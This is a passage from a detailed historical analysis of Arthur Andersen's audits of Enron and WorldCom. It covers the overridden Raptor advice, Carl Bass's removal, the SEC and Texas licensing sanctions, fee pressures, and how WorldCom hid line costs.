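Stewart did not habitually put economic substance above the rules, so his doubts about the Raptors are hard to dismiss as excessive caution. In August 1999 a colleague suggested that the accounting for another deal might conflict with the concepts statements of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which set out what accounts are meant to achieve. Stewart replied that this framework had little to do with how the firm answered everyday questions. His reply also suggests a limit to the PSG's advice. Experts who answer one narrow question at a time can approve every part of a set of accounts that misleads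 as a whole, which is close to what Batson thought had happened at Enron.

### The 2001 Raptor dispute

By the end of 2000, two of the four Raptors could not cover the losses they were contracted to absorb. Enron wanted to account for all four together, so that spare capacity in the other two would offset the shortfall.

The Raptors were separate entities, and each owed Enron money. If one debtor cannot pay, the creditor has a loss, even if another debtor has plenty of cash. Enron therefore had to look at each Raptor by itself and record a loss on any that could not pay, unless the strong Raptors had truly taken on the weak ones' obligations.

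Neuhausen and Bass described what happened next when they testified in May 2002 at Andersen's trial for obstruction of justice. According to Fox News, Duncan argued before the PSG for an approach that would help Enron avoid a $300 million loss in the first quarter of 2001. The loss would have equaled almost a third of Enron's reported net income for 2000. Stewart and Bass concluded that Enron would still have to report the entities separately under its plan, but Duncan's team disregarded their advice. Neuhausen told the court that Duncan had "pushed to excess on aggressive interpretation".

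The audit team then approved a different way of handling the Raptors' problems. Bass disagreed with that too, and testified that it was not a "substantive fix". That spring Enron put another 12 million of its own shares into the Raptors. Batson found that Enron's officers did not ask the board to approve this. With help from in-house lawyers, they relied on an earlier resolution that let managers carry out derivative deals on up to 50 million shares. The extra shares could support the Raptors only while Enron's share price held up, and it had already been falling.

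Neuhausen and Bass belonged to the group whose advice Duncan had rejected, so they had some reason to present the dispute in their own favor. But Andersen reconstructed the events in a series of conference calls in September and October 2001, decided that Bass had been right, and advised Enron that it needed to restate its earlier accounting for the Raptors. In 2008 the SEC also found that Odom, Lowther and the audit team had improperly let Enron offset the Raptors against one another at the end of 2000 and in the first quarter of 2001.

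Andersen received one more warning before then. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, took her worries about the Raptors to Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, and to James Hecker, an Andersen partner who did not work on the Enron account. Neither company took direct action.

If the PSG's advice had been binding, Stewart's view of February 2000 would have prevailed, and Enron could not have reported most of the earnings it attributed to the Raptors. Enron would also have had to record the $300 million loss about six months before the losses it announced in October 2001. But Stewart, Neuhausen and Bass all told Batson's investigators that they had not known about Enron's secret agreements to repay supposedly independent investors. Binding advice would have done little about deals that depended on those agreements unless the PSG had also demanded better evidence from the audit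 team.

### What the files recorded

An audit team that rejects expert advice should at least record honestly that it did so. If Duncan's team had written memos claiming that the PSG agreed with it, or had later rewritten such memos, the override would look less like bad judgement and more like concealment.

Neuhausen and Bass both described advice that the Enron team ignored, but neither is reported as saying that the team falsified a record of it. In the passage of the indictment that the Los Angeles Times quoted, federal prosecutors charged that the team had "directly contravened the accounting methodology approved by Andersen's own specialists", which is an accusation about the accounting rather than the record of the advice. The SEC did not accuse Odom, Lowther or Thomas Bauer, the partner who audited Enron's largest division, of misstating the PSG's views, and its findings against the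 three men do not mention the PSG.

There is firmer evidence that Andersen's Enron files were unreliable in another respect. Someone must have written or altered the memo on Project Nahanni, the Treasury bill deal, after the date on it. But the parts of the memo that Batson described concern the deal, not a dispute with the PSG.

Records of Bass's objections survived the destruction of documents in the autumn of 2001. He testified that nobody had suggested he get rid of emails or other papers showing his disapproval, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Partner Denies Orders to Shred*. Neuhausen deleted most of his Enron emails that October. He first said he started soon after a reminder of the firm's document policy, but conceded under cross-examination that he might have started earlier. He denied wanting to hide anything.

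### Bass's removal

Enron had complained about Bass before. He testified that he stopped auditing one of its subsidiaries in 1999 because Enron found him "too rule-oriented". He continued to advise on Enron's deals in his PSG role. In March 2001, soon after the argument over combining the Raptors, Enron complained again, this time that he was too "cynical" about its transactions. The PSG then took him off Enron matters.

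Bass told the court that he was upset partly because Enron was a prominent client and the largest in Houston. He also objected that a client was in effect telling the firm whom its auditors could consult. Duncan had told Bass that he appealed to Enron on Bass's behalf, but Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, would not give way. Duncan's lawyer separately confirmed that Enron officials had complained to Duncan about Bass.

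If Duncan did make that appeal, he was asking Causey for permission that Andersen did not need. Andersen could choose its own advisers, and Duncan could have told Causey so. He could also have taken the complaint to Enron's audit committee, whose members would have had good reason to ask why the company's chief accountant wanted a particular expert kept off its audit.

The Houston partners had rejected the PSG's advice, but the PSG itself withdrew the adviser, so the head office also gave in to Enron. Enron had not silenced the group, which still had Stewart and Neuhausen, but everyone in it had seen that a critic could lose the assignment. This pressure would have worked even if Andersen had made the PSG's advice binding, because a client that can choose which experts advise on its audit has less need to have their advice overruled.

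### The SEC's sanctions in 2008

The SEC acted against four of Andersen's Enron partners on 28 January 2008, more than six years after the bankruptcy. All four settled without admitting or denying the SEC's claims. The SEC set out its case against Bauer in *In the Matter of Thomas H. Bauer, CPA* (2008).

| Partner | Role | What the SEC alleged or found | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Duncan | Engagement partner | Recklessly issued unqualified opinions on the 1998, 1999 and 2000 accounts | Injunction against further securities fraud; agreed to a permanent bar |
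| Michael Odom | Practice director | Agreed to inadequate disclosure of the prepays and faulty accounting for the Raptors | Bar, with a right to seek reinstatement after two years |
| Michael Lowther | Concurring review partner | Made the same errors as Odom and missed warning signs in Project Nahanni | Bar, with a right to seek reinstatement after two years |
| Thomas Bauer | Partner for Enron's largest division | Relied on managers' word about Chewco after Enron refused him the documents | Bar, with a right to seek reinstatement after three years |

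The bars stopped the four men from practicing as accountants before the SEC, and so from auditing companies that file accounts with it. The SEC charged only Duncan under the antifraud rules. It charged the other three with "improper professional conduct", which in their cases meant repeated unreasonable conduct that indicated a lack of competence. When it settled with Bauer, it considered his cooperation with prosecutors and his testimony at the trial of Enron's two former top executives. Lowther later met the conditions of his order, and the SEC allowed him to practice before it again, according to The Progressive Accountant's *SEC Restores CPA Who Reviewed Enron*.

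The SEC held Odom, Lowther and Bauer responsible for the accounting they approved and the evidence they accepted, but it did not treat disregard of the firm's own experts as a separate offense. This fits Andersen's division of work, since the partners who had the power to decide were also the ones blamed. But they were blamed years after the decisions, while an Andersen partner could face a client's displeasure within weeks.

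### The Texas case against Bass

Bass was not among the four, but the state board that licensed him tried to end his career. On 3 November 2005, the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy (2005) announced a complaint against him, Bauer and five other accountants who had worked on Enron audits.

The complaint concerned work Bass did before he gave the warnings he is known for. He was the engagement partner for the 1997 and 1998 audits of JEDI, the investment partnership whose debts Enron kept off its balance sheet with the help of Chewco. He also shared responsibility for the audit of the Enron subsidiary that managed JEDI. The cash that kept Chewco from qualifying as independent came from JEDI, so it passed through accounts that Bass's team was examining.

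The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy alleged that Bass should have investigated JEDI's payments to Chewco and discovered that they caused Chewco to fail the 3 percent test. It also alleged that he left much of the audit planning to junior staff without explaining Chewco to them, and that he should have demanded that Bauer tell him everything that had been checked. Andersen issued its opinion on JEDI's 1997 accounts on 30 April 1998, about two months after its report on Enron's. According to the board, Bass's team had a second chance to find the error, and he should have told the main Enron team what JEDI's auditors had learned.

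*Texas State Board of Public Accountancy v. Carl Bass* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2012) summarizes the findings of the two administrative law judges who heard the evidence. The judges called the accountants "able auditors" but found that they had made serious mistakes of professional judgement, which contributed to the misstatements in Enron's 1997 and 1998 accounts. Bass and Bauer, they found, had violated standards in designing and supervising the audits and had failed to check for transactions that would disqualify Chewco.

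The judges did not accept fraud by Enron's managers or collusion with outsiders as the primary cause of the auditors' failures. The accountants had access to documents with evidence that Chewco lacked the necessary equity, and they relied too heavily on what Enron's managers told them. Enron's deception was an obvious defense, and Bass had told Batson under oath that he did not know about the side agreements and would not have approved the accounting if he had.

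Even so, the judges recommended only that Bass and Bauer be admonished and pay a financial penalty and costs, which would have let them keep their licenses. The board adopted most of the judges' findings but rejected that recommendation and revoked both licenses. It reasoned that the two men had held senior positions on an audit that Andersen itself considered high-risk, and that their violations were serious. Its members debated at length whether Bass was as responsible as Bauer, and decided that he should receive the same sanction.

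Other accountants named in the complaint fared better, according to Edelman and Nicholson's *Arthur Anderson Auditors and Enron*. The board dismissed the complaints against James Brown and Jennifer Stevenson, reprimanded Andrew Schuleman, and gave Patricia Grutzmacher a three-year probated suspension. It had already revoked Duncan's license in a separate case, after a 2002 complaint.

According to CBS News' *Accountants, Texas Board Still At Odds Over Enron*, many accountants saw Bass as a hero for telling his superiors that something was wrong at Enron, while the board considered him unfit for the profession. The two judgements concern different work. Bass could have audited JEDI badly in 1998 and still been right about the Raptors in 2001. His later objections do not make up for the earlier audits, but they are relevant to whether he was still a danger to the public a decade afterward.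 The board was not punishing him for speaking up, but a young accountant could easily conclude that it was after comparing his fate with that of Lowther, who approved the Raptors and later returned to practice before the SEC.

Bass, Bauer and Grutzmacher each went to court. They argued that the board had broken the state's open-meetings law by deciding their cases in closed sessions with its lawyer and returning to public session only to ratify the result. A trial judge agreed, declared the orders void and barred the board from prosecuting the three again for the same conduct.

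The Texas Court of Appeals reversed that ruling on 24 February 2012. The judges explained that state law required the board to make its final decision in public, and that it had done so. Its members had debated the cases in open session for two and a half hours and had voted publicly on each final order at a later meeting. Even if the closed sessions had been improper, that would not have invalidated the later public votes.

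The court threw out the ban on further prosecution and sent the accountants' remaining claims back to the trial court. It did not decide whether the mistakes in the JEDI audits justified taking away Bass's license. The revocation would stand unless one of the remaining claims succeeded.

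## How far did fees and the wish to keep Enron shape the audit?

The Houston partners who overrode the PSG were also responsible for keeping Enron as a client, and in 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $1 million a week. The size of the fees is fairly well established, but their effect on the audit is harder to determine, because Andersen's partners wrote far more about Enron's accounting than about what the fees meant to them.

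### What Enron paid

By Batson's count, Enron paid Andersen $120.8 million over three years. It paid $26.5 million in 1998. The next year its payments rose by 75 percent, to $46.4 million, and in 2000 they rose by only 3 percent, to $47.9 million.

The figure most often quoted for 2000 is $52 million. It appears in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), which divides it into about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, had given Congress the same two parts in December 2001. (The transcript from the House Committee on Financial Services prints his total as $59 million, but the parts add up to $52 million.)

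The gap between $47.9 million and $52 million may come from timing, since what a company pays during a year can differ from what its auditor charges for that year's work. The two totals may also cover different businesses. Andersen Consulting, a sister business, was separating from the audit firm in 2000, and Berardino specified that part of the money was for consulting "done by Arthur Andersen". Other totals are further apart. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says* gave $47.5 million, while the appeals court that heard Andersen's obstruction case put the revenue from Enron at $58 million in *United States v Arthur Andersen LLP*. By any of these figures, Enron was one of Andersen's largest clients, and the differences are too small to affect the argument about motive.

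A much larger figure, $100 million, also circulated, but it was a forecast of total fees, and Andersen never received anything like that much. The forecast came up at the February 2001 meeting where Andersen's partners decided whether to keep Enron as a client. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described Berardino rejecting on television the idea that Andersen had been less vigilant because it was getting $100 million a year in consulting fees from Enron.

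### What the "consulting" was

Berardino told Congress that people were wrong to think the $27 million had paid for work such as installing computer systems. He testified that $13 million was for consulting and that the bulk was for audit-related work, tax work and work that only an auditor could do. By his own numbers, that "bulk" was about $14 million, just over half of the $27 million. His correction still matters because it means true consulting made up a quarter of the $52 million.

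Batson sorted Andersen's fees by type of work and found that most came from attesting to Enron's internal controls and accounts, and from advising on how to design and carry out its SPE transactions. This is more troubling than a large contract for computer systems would have been. An auditor who installs a payroll system has a financial reason to please the client, but that system is a small part of what the auditor later has to judge. Andersen advised on the structures that determined Enron's reported profit, cash flow and debt, and then had to decide whether the results were fair.

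According to the investigation by Enron's directors, Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, on top of its regular audit fees. About $1.3 million of Andersen's bills related to the Raptors. CNN Money (2002) reported that Berardino confirmed the $5.7 million to Congress but described the work as reviewing SPEs over five years.

The $5.7 million is less than 5 percent of what Enron paid Andersen from 1998 through 2000. If money influenced Andersen's view of the Raptors, the $1.3 million it received for working on them was probably not the main reason. Andersen had far more to lose if it refused and Enron moved its whole account to another firm.

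The advice could also have affected the audit even if Andersen had given it for free. Once Andersen had helped design a structure, rejecting it at the end of the year meant telling Enron that Andersen's own advice had been wrong, after Enron had relied on it to sign contracts and report quarterly profits. Accountants call this the self-review problem.

Enron's directors saw an advantage in having Andersen do internal auditing and consulting as well as the outside audit, a combination Enron called an "integrated audit". Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor who chaired the audit committee for more than ten years, told the Senate subcommittee that Enron had paid Andersen "some pretty hefty fees" to be involved in new transactions from the beginning, so that the accounting judgements would be made properly. This reasoning has some merit, because an auditor who sees a deal in draft can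 stop it more easily than one who first sees it after the company has completed it.

But the arrangement works only if the auditor is willing to stop the deal. It also leaves nobody outside the audit to take a fresh look at the deal. Michael Sutton, a former chief accountant of the SEC, called the integrated audit a "terrible idea". John Wakeham, an Enron director and accountant, had worried that Andersen might be too close to Enron's managers. Most of the other directors told the subcommittee's staff that this had not concerned them.

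### A small client for the firm, a large one for its partners

Andersen's worldwide revenue was a little over $9 billion in its 2001 financial year, so the $52 million in fees from Enron was roughly 0.6 percent of the total. Andersen could have lost Enron as a client without much harm.

Andersen could not survive the loss of its reputation, which ought to have made it cautious. Suppose keeping Enron risked a scandal that would cost Andersen one year's revenue. If the chance of that scandal was above about 0.6 percent, the expected loss exceeded the $52 million Enron paid. This is only a rough guide, because it compares revenue with revenue and ignores costs. Andersen eventually lost its entire US audit business, so the true break-even chance was even lower. On this reasoning, a firm of Andersen's size had little to gain from a client it graded "maximum" risk.

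Enron mattered much more to Andersen's Houston office than to the firm as a whole. It probably supplied well over a tenth of the office's revenue, even though other offices did some of the work and earned part of Enron's fees. If Houston had earned all $52 million, the office would have needed more than $520 million a year in revenue for Enron's share to fall below a tenth. At Andersen's worldwide average of about $110,000 per employee, that would have taken some 4,700 people, or one in six of its US workforce.

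The share was even higher for David Duncan, the engagement partner. By the late 1990s the Enron team had more than 100 people, according to the appeals court, and many worked only at Enron's headquarters. If Enron had left, Duncan would have lost the team and probably most of the revenue he managed.

An engagement partner who confronted a client could face a near-certain loss, while the damage from a bad audit might never come, and if it did, thousands of other partners and employees would share it. The fraction of a firm's revenue that comes from one client is therefore a poor measure of the pressure on the partner who signs the audit opinion.

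The strength of that pressure depended on how Andersen paid and promoted its partners. Partners in an accounting firm own it and share its profits. Duncan's personal stake in Enron's fees would have been tiny if Andersen divided its profits without regard to who served which client, but large if pay and promotion followed the growth of a partner's own clients. Richard Baker, the congressman who chaired the December 2001 hearing, presumed that an auditor in the field gained nothing directly from a lucrative contract, and doubted that the fees had much influence on anyone examining the books.

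An email that Batson found points the other way. In October 1999 James Edwards of Andersen congratulated Thomas Bauer, who audited Enron's largest division, and "the entire Enron team" on their "unbelievable results". He cited $47 million in fees and 88 percent growth, which had made Enron the firm's largest client "by a wide margin". (Andersen's financial year did not match the calendar year, which may explain why Batson's figures show slower growth.) The email does not establish that anyone's pay rose, but it shows Edwards praising auditors for how much their client had paid, a few months after the PSG's Benjamin Neuhausen had warned Duncan about LJM1.

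The loss of Andersen Consulting probably added to the pressure to sell. In 1989 Andersen had separated its consultants and auditors into two businesses under one parent, with the more profitable business paying part of its profits to the other. In practice the consultants paid the auditors. They resented this, as well as the audit side's decision to build a consulting practice of its own. An arbitrator let them leave in 2000, and they renamed their business Accenture. Without their payments, Arthur Andersen had more reason to sell extra services to its existing clients. The split cannot explain the jump in Enron's fees in 1999, before the arbitrator ruled, although the two sides had been in open dispute since late 1997. It helps more to explain why Andersen's partners were thinking about $100 million in fees in early 2001.

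### The meeting of February 2001

Fourteen senior Andersen partners met on 5 February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. Another partner, Michael Jones, emailed a summary of the discussion to Duncan and Bauer the next day, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published long extracts from the email. When the email became public in January 2002, Andersen called the meeting a standard annual review, according to The Independent's *Andersen considered dumping Enron a year ago*. Andersen did review its clients every year, so the meeting alone is not evidence that the partners were alarmed.

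What they talked about is more revealing. They had a "significant discussion" of Enron's dealings with the LJM partnerships, covering these points:

- how much the deals contributed to Enron's reported income, and how much they kept off its balance sheet
- Andrew Fastow's conflict of interest as the manager of LJM, and how much LJM paid him
- what the footnotes to the accounts disclosed
- what Enron's directors thought of the deals, and what Andersen and Enron's managers had told them
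- whether Andersen had tested the deals enough to understand their economics and substance.

The partners also discussed the profits Enron recorded by revaluing its contracts at estimated market prices, which the email called "intelligent gambling". They noted that Enron depended on completing transactions to meet its financial targets, that it often worked in areas where no specific rules existed, and that it structured its deals aggressively. Andersen already knew all of this. Its written risk assessments for 1999 and 2000 had listed "Form over substance transactions" among their comments on Enron.

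The partners also had figures for how much Enron's accounting methods and the LJM deals had added to its results. Batson traced this analysis, which Andersen never shared with the audit committee, to the slides for this meeting. So the people deciding whether to keep Enron knew how heavily it relied on these techniques.

The partners decided to keep Enron as a client. According to the email, Andersen seemed to have suitable staff and procedures to serve Enron and manage "our engagement risks". An engagement risk is a risk to the audit firm, so the partners could have been confident that Andersen could defend its work and still have left investors with a misleading picture.

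Fees came up too, but accounts of how much they mattered differ. Fox News reported that the partners estimated Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, a figure the appeals court treated as a projection for the following year. CNN Money (2002) reported in January 2002 that the money was "a primary consideration" in the decision. That paraphrase looks too strong, because the email passage the subcommittee quoted gave a reason about people and processes. The partners may have mentioned $100 million because they looked forward to earning it, or because they were asking whether such a large sum would make them look less independent. Either way, they must have expected to sell Enron many more services, since its fees had barely grown in 2000 and the cost of auditing a company does not normally double in a year.

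Berardino visited Enron's headquarters the same month. Enron's directors told the subcommittee's staff that they had not known about the visit and did not know what he discussed there. In March the PSG took Carl Bass off Enron matters at the client's request.

### "Extreme" and "significant"

The fourteen partners saw the slide on which Duncan's team wrote that applying GAAP to Enron's structured transactions often required "extreme" judgement. The version the audit committee saw on 12 February used "significant" instead.

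Andersen described Enron's accounts for 2000 in softer terms at the meeting where it was supposed to be frank than it had at an earlier internal meeting. The difference was a single adjective, but it matters more because these were the first full-year accounts to which the new duty of frank discussion applied.

Duncan may still have said "extreme" aloud, although the typed notes that suggest it are undated. During the presentation, Enron's corporate secretary wrote on a copy of the slides that accounting rules had "not kept up" with the company's practices in some areas and that "some interpretation is necessary". That is much milder, but the secretary wrote down only a few words and could easily have left out a stronger remark.

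Duncan had given a blunt warning before. In February 1999 Andersen gave the committee a page that rated Enron's main accounting issues as high risk. Duncan's copy carried a handwritten note that many of the practices "push limits" and that others could take a different view of them. Bauer's lawyer later confirmed that Duncan had discussed this with the committee. Jaedicke did not recall hearing that anything pushed limits. He testified that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the transactions, even with Enron's managers out of the room, the usual answer was "one of comfort".

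Andersen therefore did tell the committee about some of Enron's risks. Batson's more serious criticism is that its slides attributed the risk to Enron's complicated business, when much of it came from aggressive accounting techniques that Enron had chosen and Andersen had supported. Directors could have told the managers to stop using a technique, but they could do little about the business being complicated. The change of wording in 2001 fits this habit of describing the problem without suggesting that the committee needed to act. The two versions of the slide do not show who changed the word or why. Whoever changed it may have feared angering Enron's managers, or may have just thought "extreme" sounded unprofessional.

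The audit committee might have discovered Andersen's doubts if it had pressed harder. It reviewed Andersen's independence once a year, relying largely on Andersen's own answers. Outside official meetings, Jaedicke rarely had any contact with Andersen, and the other members interviewed by the subcommittee's staff had never contacted the firm about Enron. Andersen had given the committee a summary of its fees in May 2000, but several members thought the fees unimportant. In August 2001, Andersen was still assuring the committee that it considered independence "the cornerstone of its profession".

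Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit to being too close to a company's managers. He replied that auditors "would not last very long if they did that". He meant this as a defense of Enron's audit committee, but if an auditor would lose the client by admitting a lack of independence, the committee learns almost nothing by asking.

### From Andersen to Enron

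Batson counted at least 86 Andersen accountants who left to work for Enron between 1989 and 2000, about seven a year. Some became key executives in Enron's accounting and treasury departments. Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer who wanted Bass off the account, had come from Andersen. Berardino told Congress that Enron employed 600 certified public accountants. If all 86 had been certified and had stayed, they would have made up about one in seven of that group.

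Staff moves from Andersen to Enron could have weakened the audit in two ways. An auditor who hopes to be hired by Enron has a reason not to offend the people who hire there, even if the auditor is junior and has no stake in Andersen's profits. Auditors may also find it harder to challenge a former colleague, who knows how the firm plans its tests and which arguments its partners accept.

But companies often hire from their auditors because they need people who understand the rules, and this can help investors if those people keep honest books. Sherron Watkins, the vice president who warned Kenneth Lay about the Raptors, had also worked for Andersen, which may be why she thought of calling a partner there. The count of 86 departures would be stronger evidence if other large clients had hired far fewer people from their auditors, or if the accountants who left had been noticeably lenient beforehand.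 Batson's number alone shows only that the two companies were unusually familiar with each other's staff, or at least had many chances to be.

### Motive

The best evidence that commercial pressure affected the audit is that Duncan approved a plan he thought was bad. When Neuhausen told him in May 1999 that a partnership run by Fastow was a terrible idea, Duncan replied a few days later that he "really couldn't agree more", but that Andersen would accept the plan if Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board discussed and approved it. The board did so at a special meeting by teleconference, with few questions. Duncan's condition was a real safeguard, but it depended on directors who did not know that their auditor thought the plan was a bad idea.

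Andersen's accounting judgement on the LJM partnerships followed a similar course. The partnerships had to be outside Enron's control, but Enron's finance chief, Fastow, managed them. He argued that the outside investors could remove him. An internal Andersen memo noted that this would take supermajorities in two separate votes and called the requirement "at the very upper limit of what may be acceptable", but Andersen accepted it.

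The strongest objections came from the PSG, whose members did not have to keep Enron happy, while the partners who approved the deals did. This also seems significant, because it is what we would expect if the wish to keep a client bends judgement. But the PSG's members also knew more about difficult accounting questions, and they saw Enron's deals one at a time and from a distance. These differences could have produced the same disagreement even if money had not influenced anyone's judgement.

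Andersen accepted Chewco in 1997, and Enron was already using prepays that year, well before the surge in fees in 1999. This timing counts against the idea that a boom in consulting corrupted a sound audit. But Enron was already a valuable client in 1997, so the wish to keep it could still have played a part. Berardino told Congress that clients pay their auditors whether the work is auditing or consulting. He was arguing against singling out consulting, and he denied that Enron's fees had compromised Andersen's independence. By the same reasoning, though, a ban on consulting would still have left Andersen with a client paying $25 million a year for its audit.

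Duncan's personal interests do not easily explain the decision at the February 2001 meeting, because fourteen senior partners made it and most of them presumably had other clients. On the rough arithmetic above, a firm that took the danger seriously should have been willing to give Enron up. Perhaps the partners cared more about growth than about a remote disaster, or they may have believed what Jones wrote, that good people and processes could control the risk. These explanations overlap, because people more easily believe a risk is manageable when it comes with a valuable client, and they may not notice that the fees have influenced them.

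Batson did not need to determine Andersen's motive, because neither of the legal claims he considered against the firm requires proof of it. It is reasonable to infer that Andersen's partners gave Enron the benefit of the doubt because they wanted to keep it as a client. The Edwards email, Duncan's reply to Neuhausen and Bass's removal all support this. The evidence that any partner approved accounts he believed to be false in return for fees is much weaker. The email summarizing the February meeting describes no such trade, and the partners' stated confidence in their own people and processes suggests that many of them thought they were doing the job properly.

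## How did WorldCom's fraud get past Andersen?

WorldCom's managers hid the fraud from Andersen, whereas at Enron, Andersen's partners understood most of the deals that distorted the accounts and had helped to design some of them. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Andersen knew about the largest part of WorldCom's fraud. But Andersen missed the false entries in three annual audits, even though they were enormous, often in round numbers, and easy to see in the company's main accounting record.

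Much of the evidence comes from *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written by three directors who joined WorldCom's board after the fraud came to light. Andersen's staff refused to speak to them, and the executives at the center of the fraud did not give interviews either. The directors obtained what seemed to be all of Andersen's formal working papers for 1999 to 2002, but only a small portion of the files that individual auditors kept at their desks. Dick Thornburgh, a former US attorney general, conducted a separate investigation for the bankruptcy court and eventually interviewed six former Andersen employees.

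### Two ways to cut line costs

Investors watched WorldCom's line costs as a share of its revenue. The company reported a steady share of about 42 percent, when the true one was typically above 50 percent. According to Beresford and colleagues, WorldCom lowered the reported figure in two main ways.

In 1999 and 2000, WorldCom reduced its reported line costs (what it paid other carriers to carry its traffic) by about $3.3 billion by releasing reserves. A telephone company may wait months for another carrier's bill, so it has to estimate the cost, record it immediately and set up a reserve (an "accrual") to cover the bill. If it sets aside $100 million and later learns that it will need only $92 million, it may release the surplus $8 million, which lowers its reported costs and raises its pre-tax profit by that amount. WorldCom released reserves without checking whether there was any surplus.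 It also saved up surpluses for quarters when it wanted better results, and used reserves that it had set up for other purposes, such as tax. By the end of 2000 it had few large reserves left.

WorldCom then began to capitalize line costs, recording them as assets. The effect is easiest to see with a made-up company that moves $100 million of its line costs into an asset and writes the asset off over ten years:

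| | Correct accounts | After capitalizing $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Line costs | $500 million | $400 million |
| Write-off of the new asset | none | $10 million |
| Other costs | $480 million | $480 million |
| Pre-tax profit | $20 million | $110 million |
| Line costs as a share of revenue | 50 percent | 40 percent |

The company has paid out the same amount of cash, but its reported profit is more than five times as high. If business is the same the next year and it stops capitalizing costs, its profit will be only $10 million, because it must still write off a tenth of the asset. To avoid that drop, it has to capitalize costs again. David Myers, WorldCom's controller, later told its internal auditors that once the entries started, it was difficult to stop making them.

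WorldCom capitalized line costs in five consecutive quarters, starting in the first quarter of 2001. The amounts were $544 million, $560 million, $743 million, $841 million and $818 million, about $3.5 billion in all. Without capitalizing these costs, it would have reported a pre-tax loss in three of the five quarters. In the first quarter of 2002, for example, it reported a profit of $240 million instead of a loss of $578 million.

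WorldCom's own accountants had already rejected the idea of treating the cost of unused network capacity as an asset. When a manager suggested this in July 2000, Myers and Buddy Yates, the director of general accounting, replied that they could find no support for it in the accounting rules. On 17 April 2001, the managers responsible for line costs reported that they could not cut those costs to the level head office wanted. Nine days later, WorldCom announced that line costs were 42 percent of revenue.

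Employees indicated that Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, decided how much to capitalize. He argued in June 2002 that WorldCom had leased the extra capacity to serve future customers, so it should record the cost when those customers began to pay. Some of WorldCom's directors found this reasonable. But the leases were a running cost whether or not WorldCom was using the capacity. The amounts capitalized also far exceeded the cost of the unused capacity that managers had identified, and WorldCom put some of them into accounts for furniture and fixtures. The only consistent result of these entries was that reported line costs stayed at 42 percent of revenue.

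Beresford and colleagues counted $9.25 billion of improper entries in total, in millions of dollars:

| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | First quarter of 2002 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line costs | 598 | 2,870 | 3,063 | 798 | 7,329 |
| Revenue | 205 | 328 | 358 | 67 | 958 |
| Selling and administrative costs | 46 | 283 | 181 | 25 | 535 |
| Other | 89 | 393 | −4 | −50 | 428 |
| Total | 938 | 3,874 | 3,598 | 840 | 9,250 |

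Some of the revenue entries only moved income from one heading to another, so the total slightly overstates the effect on profit.

### An audit of controls

In a traditional audit, the auditor checks a sample of entries and balances against evidence such as bills and contracts. Andersen told WorldCom's audit committee in September 2000 that it instead identified the main risks to the accounts and then examined the company's controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud. One control required an approved form for every construction project before anyone spent money on it. Where the controls seemed sound, Andersen did little testing of the figures.

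According to the *Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (2003), Andersen audited individual transactions while WorldCom was small, and obtained printouts from its ledger on request. As the company grew, Andersen apparently decided that a full audit of this kind was no longer feasible. The concern was reasonable, since no audit team could check more than a tiny fraction of a global carrier's transactions, while a control that works is evidence about every transaction that passes through it. Relying on controls was common, and generally accepted auditing standards (GAAS) allowed it.

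But internal controls don't detect entries that bypass them, and senior managers are best able to bypass them. In October 1999, the SEC's chief accountant warned that auditors were relying on internal controls for much of their assurance, although the managers in charge of those controls were the same group that committed fraud.

Andersen's audit of WorldCom's capital spending missed the fraud because it sampled from a list that did not include the fraudulent entries. According to the SEC, the team led by Melvin Dick selected 23 projects from $4.1 billion of construction in progress and checked, among other things, that each had an approved form. The fraudulent entries had no forms because they had never been projects, so even a sample ten times as large from the same list would have missed them.

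Comparing two totals would have been more useful. WorldCom had given Andersen a schedule showing $6.4 billion of additions to its property and equipment in the first nine months of 2001, $2.3 billion more than the pool from which the team drew its sample. The team did not reconcile the figures. It also tested no additions made after 30 September, and in the fourth quarter WorldCom capitalized another $841 million of line costs, nearly half of all the additions it recorded that quarter.

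Comparing the line costs on the schedules Andersen tested with those in the published accounts would also have exposed the problem. The costs on the schedules were much higher because the schedules left out the fraudulent entries.

Andersen also compared WorldCom's results from one quarter to the next, partly with software that looked for unusual changes. When these comparisons showed none, Andersen concluded that it didn't need to investigate further. But WorldCom's managers were making false entries to keep the figures steady. Prices and demand were falling across the industry, so a cost ratio that stayed at 42 percent should have looked odd. Beresford and colleagues found that Andersen had also misapplied the software in several cases, for example by comparing the whole company in one quarter with part of it in another.

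Beresford and colleagues found no evidence that Andersen had tested the international line cost reserves that WorldCom managed in the United States. A WorldCom department director recalled that Andersen had last asked about them in 1997. Managers removed about $1.2 billion from these reserves between late 1999 and the end of 2000, roughly a fifth of the total.

The entries were large enough to matter. Thornburgh reported that Andersen treated errors of $175.7 million or more as material in the 2001 audit, and the smallest of that year's four capitalization entries was three times that size.

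### "Maximum risk", moderate fraud risk

As with Enron, Andersen rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client. Its SMART tool rated WorldCom "high", and the audit team raised the rating by hand. One reviewing partner wrote in 1999, "If this job is not maximum, none are." Yet Andersen rated the risk of fraud as moderate or lower in every year from 1999 to 2001.

The two ratings are less contradictory than they seem. Andersen gave the top rating because the telecommunications industry was volatile and WorldCom needed a high share price to make the acquisitions it planned. These are mainly reasons to think the company might fail and its auditor might be sued. Andersen weighed them against its belief that the managers were honest and experienced. But a company that needs a high share price also has a motive to invent profits, so the reasons for the top rating should have raised the fraud rating too.

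Andersen's files contained other reasons for doubt. *First Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (Thornburgh, 2002) lists ratings that Andersen gave WorldCom when planning its audits. Andersen rated the risk from overly aggressive revenue or earnings targets as "significant". It rated WorldCom only "fair" on its policies to prevent and detect fraud, its behavior toward the audit, and its willingness to allow unrestricted access to information and staff.

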